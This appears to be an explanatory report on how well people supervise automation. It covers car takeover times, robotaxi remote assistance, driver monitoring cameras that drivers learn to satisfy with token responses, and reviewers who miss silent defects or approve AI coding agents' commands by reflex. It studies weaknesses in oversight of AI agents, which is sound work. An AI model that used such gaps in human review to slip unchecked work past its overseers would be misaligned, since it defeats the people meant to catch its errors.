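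The effect of practice is more worrying. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had just done another. The delivery driver may have used her van for months without an emergency, so her response is likely to be slower than an average that includes second and third attempts.

At 70 mph, the delivery driver's van would travel about 85 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, before she did anything. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, gives a typical braking distance of 75 metres from that speed. She would therefore need about 160 metres in total to stop before the lorry. If she took 10 seconds to take over, the van would travel about 313 metres before she braked, and she would need almost 390 metres to stop.

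### The slow tail

The median takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because half of all drivers take longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take over in a simulator when there was no emergency. They took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been monitoring the system. The University of Southampton's summary of the research, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), gives a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, which means the slowest driver would have covered about 800 metres before taking over.

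These drivers could take their time, and some may have finished a sentence before reaching for the controls. The experiment shows how widely response times vary when the request is routine, such as one to take over before leaving a motorway. It does not show that anyone needs 25 seconds to brake for a lorry. Designers who base the warning on experiments on urgent takeovers may rush drivers in routine ones, causing the sudden braking or swerving that the warning was meant to prevent.

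Researchers have also tried to find out how much warning drivers need in an emergency. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, describes an experiment that tested warnings of 4, 6 and 8 seconds. With 8 seconds, performance did not differ significantly from manual driving. Another study recommended 7 seconds. But an experiment with few drivers can easily miss a difference, and it will rarely include the slowest person in a thousand.

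Drivers who are unusually slow to take over matter if enough people use the feature. Suppose a country's cars make a million urgent takeover requests a year. A warning long enough for 95 per cent of takeovers would be too short for 50,000 of them, and one long enough for 99.9 per cent would be too short for 1,000. Some laws specify a minimum transition period, and the same calculation applies to whatever period they set.

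Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average times also had more variable times, so an average gives some indication of the spread. But they warn against using their results to set a safe warning period or estimate the chance of a crash. Accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out people who never responded, for whom a warning period matters most.

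If a driver needs 6 seconds to take back control when the average is under 3, she may have been careless, but the average alone isn't enough to prove it. A court would want to know how widely drivers vary in similar conditions, what she was doing beforehand and how urgent the situation looked to her.

### Steering after the takeover

A driver may take hold of the wheel long before regaining proper control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured what happened in the first minute after a simulated car handed back control on a motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another it did so when the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds.

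For about the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. They made many more over the next 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering took 35 to 40 seconds in total to settle. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. When the car handed back control because drivers were looking away, their gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. They did better when the handover came at a regular interval, presumably because they were expecting it.

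The 40-second figure is the time drivers' steering took to become steady, and they could have braked or avoided a hazard much earlier. The experiment also included no fully manual drive, so it cannot show how far the steering differed from these people's normal driving. The paper's participant numbers are slightly inconsistent, since it reports results for 37 of 46 people after losing data from 12, which would leave 34.

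Despite these limits, the result shows why a quick first response is a poor measure of a successful takeover. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds and then has to swerve around an obstacle is steering when drivers in this experiment had the least steady control. If another car hits hers, the record may show that she was in control at impact, even though the automation had handed over only seconds earlier.

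### From simulators to roads

Drivers in a simulator know they can't die in a crash, which might make them respond more slowly than they would on a real road. But they also know that researchers are watching, and they often expect something to happen, which might speed up their responses. It is hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla Model S on two English motorways using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The experimenters asked the drivers to take over when it felt safe. The median time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 on the road, but the longest times were 25.75 and 15.41 seconds.

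The difference may have had several causes. The road drivers had extra training and experience with driver assistance, and a safety driver sat beside them. They could take over with the pedals, the steering wheel or a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen. In both groups, the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, far more often than in ordinary use, so the drivers had little time to lose track of the driving.

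Eriksson and colleagues concluded that the simulator had relative validity, meaning that it can show which conditions make people faster or slower even if the times themselves are wrong. They based this mainly on a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of takeover times. But they had sorted each set from shortest to longest before comparing them. Any two sorted lists rise together, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. It shows that the two distributions had a similar shape, but not that holding a phone, for example, would slow people by a similar amount on the road.

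Relative validity is plausible on other grounds, because earlier comparisons of simulated and real driving have often found effects in the same direction. Simulator results are therefore reasonable evidence that using a phone slows a takeover, but weak evidence that a particular driver should have responded in 2.7 seconds.

People can also respond very quickly on real roads. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report in which test drivers responded in 0.84 seconds on average across 272 failures of the company's self-driving prototypes. These drivers were professionals whose whole job was to watch for such failures, so their times are a poor standard for someone driving home from work.

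### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

Most takeover experiments measure how soon people act once they know they should. Trent Victor and colleagues studied what happens when people see the danger but don't realise they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), they reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom met an obstacle after half an hour of highly reliable automation.

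*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those 76 drives in more detail. The participants sat in a real Volvo on a test track in Sweden, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The researchers explained the system's limits beforehand, including that it might not respond to objects in the lane, and reminded participants to watch the road if they looked away too much. Some participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

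The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car. Participants could first see it about 11 seconds before they would reach it, but then the car ahead blocked their view. By the time they were about 3 seconds away, that car had moved aside and the obstacle was fully visible again. The participants' car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle while looking at it. Requiring people to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to the crash rate. Drivers who crashed generally looked surprised, steered and braked later than those who didn't, and some never touched the wheel.

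Nearly all the drivers who crashed told researchers that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. About three-quarters realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo, told The Irish Times (*The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*) that even when the manual clearly explains what a car cannot see, with some people "it seems like they can't help trusting the car".

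In Endsley's terms, these drivers perceived the obstacle but made the wrong projection, thinking the car was about to brake or steer. Neither a camera tracking their eyes nor a sensor in the wheel would have revealed that mistake.

However, Pipkorn and colleagues cite a later analysis of the preceding half-hour, which found that about 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Some of them may have learned too little about the situation before the final few seconds. Earlier inattention may therefore have contributed to the crashes, even though the drivers were looking at the obstacle at the end.

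All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation to handle the obstacle, but the researchers asked them after the event, when hitting a garbage bag might have changed their answers. The participants, whom The Irish Times describes as employees, may also have expected the safety driver to prevent anything serious, and might have been more cautious on a public road. But they had also received more instruction and closer supervision than most car buyers, and more than a quarter still failed to act.

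### Skills that fade

A person who understands what has gone wrong may no longer know how to fix it. Research on airline pilots partly supports Bainbridge's prediction that manual skills fade with disuse, though some skills seem to last much better than others.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on did worse at these mental tasks.

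Other pilots did show a loss of manual precision. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups also flew different types of aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Together, the studies suggest that an occasional landing by hand may keep a pilot's control skills fresh without giving much practice in diagnosing a failure.

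The most discussed evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with examinations also done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

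The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI or continue without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time to look.

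Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to its help and searched less carefully on days without it, rather than lost a skill. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth, and less careful searching would probably be easier to reverse. A trial that kept some doctors working without AI throughout, and later tested everyone on the same recorded examinations, could help to tell these explanations apart.

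## How much machine activity can one person supervise?

In most of the experiments described so far, each person supervised a single machine. Employers save more if one person supervises several, which is the last of Sheridan's six stages. But a supervisor with ten machines can attend to only one at a time, and another may need her to intervene while she is busy.

### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person takes to deal with it before she can leave it alone again, including the time she needs to work out what it is doing. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues, who study robots, discuss these measures in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). The usual formula is:

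fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. While it runs, the person supervising it can help nine other robots for a minute each before the first one needs her again. Her fan-out, the number of robots she can supervise, is 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or ten. If better controls cut each intervention to 30 seconds, her fan-out rises to 19.

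The formula gives an upper limit. It leaves the person no spare time at all, and it works only if the robots take turns.

### Why queues form

In practice, two robots may get stuck in the same minute, just after a period when their supervisor had nothing to do. Her earlier idle time doesn't help her deal with both at once.

Suppose the running times and the help times vary at random around the same averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute, and the person answers calls in the order they arrive. If both times follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption in the mathematics of queues, the chance that n of her N robots need attention at a given moment is:

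p(n) = p(0) × N!/(N − n)! × (1/9)ⁿ

These chances must add up to 1, which determines p(0), the chance that no robot needs her. With ten robots, p(0) is 0.17, so she is busy 83 per cent of the time. Each call takes a minute on average, so she completes 0.83 calls a minute, and each robot gets help about once every 12 minutes. In that time it runs for 9 minutes, waits for 2 and receives help for 1.

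| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes |

So the person with ten robots is sometimes idle and sometimes has a queue of robots waiting for her. On average, 2.5 of her robots are out of action, compared with one if no two ever needed her at once. How much this matters depends on the machine. A warehouse robot can stand still for two minutes, but a drone running out of fuel may not be able to wait that long.

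### How busy is too busy?

People start to make mistakes before they run out of time. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In their simulation, 42 Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

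By that standard, the person in the warehouse should have about eight robots, although the formula allows ten. The 70 per cent figure is a rule of thumb from simulations, and the limit may be lower for tasks that require harder thinking.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell modelled how many drones one person could control. A drone may have to wait because its operator is dealing with another one, needs time to recall what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. When Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to their model, the number of drones one person could control fell by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. The predicted number still fell by 36 per cent when the drones went ahead by themselves unless the operator objected, which should shorten queues.

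### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies avoid much of this problem by having nobody watch the cars. When a car can't determine what to do, for example at an unusual road closure, it sends a request for advice to a person in a remote centre. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent seven companies questions about these workers.

The replies describe a service in which the car detects a problem first. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, writes in the company's letter that its agents do not monitor cars and are not expected to spot when one needs help. When a car sends a request, an agent usually answers within seconds and then returns to a general pool. Tesla's staff also work through a queue of requests. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, while the other companies mostly limit their staff to giving advice.

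A vehicle can safely wait for a person to respond if it can avoid danger in the meantime. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that a lorry that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This makes it much less dangerous for one person to supervise many vehicles than it would be with Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to respond immediately.

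Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but it reported in its letter that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The website Human Progress argues from this ratio that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting help. It also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the rule. A staffing ratio can therefore reflect politics as well as how much help the cars need.

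Waymo's ratio rules out the idea that people secretly drive the cars, since 70 people can't drive thousands of cars at once, but it is weaker evidence of how often they help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If they are busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, they can spend about 74 seconds on each ride. The true figure may be far lower, but 74 seconds is enough for several short requests.

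To find out, one would need to know how often the cars request help, which determines neglect time. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo objected that the raw number of requests would mislead, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That objection is a reason to publish both the total number of requests and the number that agents answer.

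A shared pool also shortens queues. If calls arrive independently and 70 agents are each busy 70 per cent of the time, about 3 calls in 1,000 have to wait. The person with eight robots is busy for about the same share of her time, but nearly two-thirds of her calls have to wait. Waymo's pool is less flexible than this because agents answer only the types of request they have qualified for.

The larger weakness is that calls may not be independent. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at about the same time, and the company acknowledged that the backlog had delayed some responses and added to congestion. Zoox wrote in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are in real time and can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available, which could limit such backlogs.

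### How fast, and how good, is the answer?

Markey's office also compared network delays between cars and staff. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

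These figures leave out the time a person takes to pick up the request, understand the scene and reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so the person probably accounts for most of that time. As with takeover times, the average doesn't show how long the slowest replies take. But the companies all say that the car still handles collision avoidance while it waits, so a slow reply should usually hold up traffic rather than cause a crash.

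A remote agent's quick answer can still be wrong. Markey's office describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company had claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This case shows that a remote agent's mistake can affect what the car does, but not how often that safeguard fails. The office suggests that a delayed picture or unfamiliarity with American road rules may have played a part, but does not establish either.

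These workers' shifts vary widely in length. Aurora's staff work 12 hours, with breaks away from their desks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Mackworth's results would suggest even shorter stretches of work, but his volunteers had to notice rare signals for themselves. Staff who wait for a car to call them have an easier job in that respect, though they may still be slow or careless late in a shift.

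### When the machine does not ask for help

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little human input. An agent may pause for permission, but it can also make a mistake without detecting it and present the result as finished. The supervisor then has to find the mistake by checking the work.

An agent that works alone for longer usually produces more to check, which affects fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise. Suppose a person needs 2 minutes to review what an agent does in 10. Her fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or six agents. If the agent works alone for an hour at the same rate, she needs 12 minutes to review the result, and her fan-out is still six. If the agent then produces twice as much in the same time, the review takes 24 minutes and her fan-out falls to 3.5. She can supervise more agents only if she reviews faster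 or checks less of what they do.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents already produce more than people can meaningfully review. An agent may produce a plan, a written account of its reasoning, calls to other programs and a finished product, all faster than a person can read them. The user has to judge each of these while doing their own work. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

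Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Companies may then train later systems on the approvals of people who have stopped looking carefully. Their position paper draws on other people's research. The claim about volume follows fairly directly from how agents work, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, as the colonoscopy study showed.

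### Checking without finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes when nothing alerts them. In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

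Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but these extra checks often couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

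Good checking also appears to take time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably time spent fixing the code. But if we treat these figures as rough interaction times, and an agent works alone for 30 minutes between tasks, a person who misses the defects can supervise about six agents, while one who fixes them can supervise fewer than four. An employer that counts only finished tasks would prefer the person who misses the defects.

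Seeing the agent fail helped only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so a different set of defects could have produced a quite different average. Participants fixed more in the second round, after seeing their results from the first, so feedback or practice may have helped. Errors were far more common than they would be with a good agent, so people may fix a smaller share of defects at work.

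### Twice the output, thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

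The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer probably had more than twice as much code to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
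| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers had limited time for careful review and dealt with the other pull requests quickly. It is unlikely that all the extra approvals followed a careful reading, though some may have.

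He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. Perhaps the company had been reviewing too much, or the AI reviewers caught what people missed. But developers reverse a change only if somebody notices the problem, and some defects take a long time to appear. The data also leave out service failures and how hard the code will be to maintain. The study therefore gives good evidence that human review became thinner at this company, but little evidence of how that affected quality.

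### What an approval rate shows

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve them by reflex.

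The 97 per cent figure can't show that on its own, because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99 per cent. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 at random has a lower approval rate, 97 per cent, but will probably let all 10 dangerous requests through.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but this doesn't show that they review plans more carefully than commands. People can reasonably reject a harmless plan because they wanted something else, whereas they have little reason to refuse a harmless command to list some files.

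To measure how carefully people review permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, and testers who click through requests quickly may reach 50 sooner than careful ones. Developers may well take more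 care with their own files, but they would have to catch dangerous commands nearly four times as often as these testers did to stop even half of them.

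## Can design, training or the threat of blame improve supervision?

People are bad at supervising reliable machines, so some manufacturers have added sensors and software to monitor the supervisor. Employers can also reorganise the work, let supervisors practise dealing with failures, or hold them accountable for their mistakes. Researchers have found that most of these remedies help somewhat, though often with only one kind of error.

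### How a driver monitoring system works

A driver monitoring system judges whether drivers are attentive and warns them if not. Older systems measure only the turning force the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's Level 2 system was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

Newer systems use a camera. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one in detail in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report covers two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, but they must still watch the road.

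A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software assigns each look to a gaze zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen or the footwell. Only looks at the windscreen count as attentive. When the driver looks anywhere else, a timer starts, and after 5 seconds the car issues a warning, usually a message with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime follows the message 3 seconds later.

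If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a stop. Some makers also use a lockout, which keeps the automation off for the rest of the drive after repeated or ignored warnings.

The designer has to decide how long a driver can look away from the road and how long the driver must look back to reset the timer. In the cars that crashed, a 0.2-second look at the road was enough to reset it.

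### San Antonio: looking up without seeing

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E near San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph in hands-free mode. A Honda was stopped in his lane on a straight, lit road with a clear view of about 400 metres, which gave him about 12 seconds to see it. Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

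The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and back at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road reset the timer. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

None of his looks at the screen lasted longer than 2 seconds, the maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices. They were dangerous because he looked at the road so briefly in between. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57 per cent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

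The system had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning he was about 270 metres from the Honda, which was far enough to stop. He presumably looked up but did not notice the car in front of him, and within 3 seconds he was looking at the screen again.

The NTSB concluded that the navigation display had distracted the driver and that he relied too much on the automation, although he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The NTSB had a record of his glances and signs that he knew the system's limits, so it did not have to infer complacency from the accident alone, as critics of the word say investigators often do. He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles, and police found no sign that he was drunk.

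He probably didn't know that above 65 mph, the car's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid braking for signs and bridges by mistake. The owner's manual does not specifically mention it. The separate emergency braking system could in principle respond to a stationary car, but Ford said it would not expect that at night and at such a speed.

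### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman driving the same model, also in hands-free mode, hit two stationary cars at 72 mph. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. The crash happened just after 3 a.m. in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

According to the monitoring system, the driver looked at the road for all of the last 5 seconds, but a picture from its camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, because the camera could not see what was between him and the road.

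The NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone, but could not obtain it to check. It estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment.

Her speed also left little room for error. The road's shape allowed her to see at least 160 metres ahead, though another car may have blocked part of that view. A driver with the average takeover time from the simulator experiments would need all of that distance to stop from about 70 mph, but only a little over half of it from 45 mph.

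The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's impairment and to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. The evidence for overreliance is weaker here, since a drunk driver might have missed the cars with or without BlueCruise. The NTSB found that her speed and Ford's failure to make its speed-limiting feature work with BlueCruise also contributed.

### Ford's reply and the recommendations

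Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that a Ford spokesperson told CNN the company "remains committed to safety" and would seriously consider the recommendations. The spokesperson also noted that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This doesn't contradict the NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about equipment that worked as Ford designed it.

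The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019. They show that Ford learned during development that some drivers stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings to take control. Ford told the newspaper that it then improved the graphics and wording of the alerts. It also said that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, which the drivers in both crashes failed to do.

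The NTSB compared Ford's system with the tests of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety.

| What the system must handle | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warns after 5 seconds | Warns after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Does not add them up | Detects 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
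| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks away |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Ford, because the cars date from 2022 and the protocol the NTSB cites dates from 2025. It is also uncertain whether the stricter rules would have prevented the San Antonio crash. A 3-second limit would have triggered the second warning at least 2 seconds earlier, but the driver had already gone back to the screen after two warnings. A rule requiring a proper look at the road might have kept the alarm going until he saw the Honda.

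In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford for driver monitoring that adds up short distractions, distinguishes the road from objects held in front of it, and times warnings to keep eyes-off-road periods short. It also asked Ford to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and to limit speeding. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to require all new cars with Level 2 systems to have similar monitoring and to record data about the automation. The NTSB cannot force anyone to comply. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop driver-monitoring standards together, and in 2026 it closed the request to SAE International without having received a reply.

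### Drivers learn what the system measures

Two crashes can show how monitoring fails. To study how it changes ordinary driving, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has lent people cars and filmed them for weeks.

In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues followed 20 drivers, half of whom had a Volvo with partial automation. By the end of the month, the drivers using the automation were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Their attention got worse with experience, which people usually hope will improve supervision.

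Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS then studied how drivers respond to reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Fourteen people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every 3 miles, and usually responded within about 3 seconds by nudging the wheel. After the first week, the number of reminders that escalated to a more urgent stage fell by almost two-thirds.

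The longer people used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder ended, and the more often they looked away and did other things around the time of the reminders. They had learned how to stop the warnings rather than to watch the road. Counting only escalated warnings would miss this and make the reminders look very successful. The study covered only fourteen drivers and one car, and its reminders relied on the steering wheel. Drivers may find it harder to stop reminders with a token response when a good camera monitors them.

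A camera can still be fooled, or miss a driver who isn't trying to fool it. In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transport secretary for action on Tesla drivers who fall asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. Tesla had already recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to make sure that drivers pay attention.

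The videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep, and some may be staged. But even one real case would show a weakness in the monitoring system, because a sleeping driver should be much easier to detect than one whose mind has wandered.

### Giving the supervisor something to do

Monitoring is meant to correct inattention after it starts. Another approach is to change the job so that people have less reason to stop paying attention.

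Bainbridge suggested regular spells of manual control. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested the idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), a study of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the job. On a flight task like the one from 1993, participants detected few of the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. Some of them then took over the engine gauges for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than those who had not taken over.

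It made little difference whether everyone took over at a fixed time or only those who had been monitoring badly. A warehouse or control room could easily introduce such takeovers. They are riskier on a motorway because every handover includes a period of unsteady steering. A system that often returned control would also be much less appealing to drivers.

Carmakers can keep the driver involved in the steering at all times. The NTSB cites research on Level 2 systems that yield easily when the driver turns the wheel. Cars with these systems keep to the centre of the lane less precisely, but their drivers stay more engaged, perhaps because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. This only works if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it rules out the hands-free driving that carmakers advertise.

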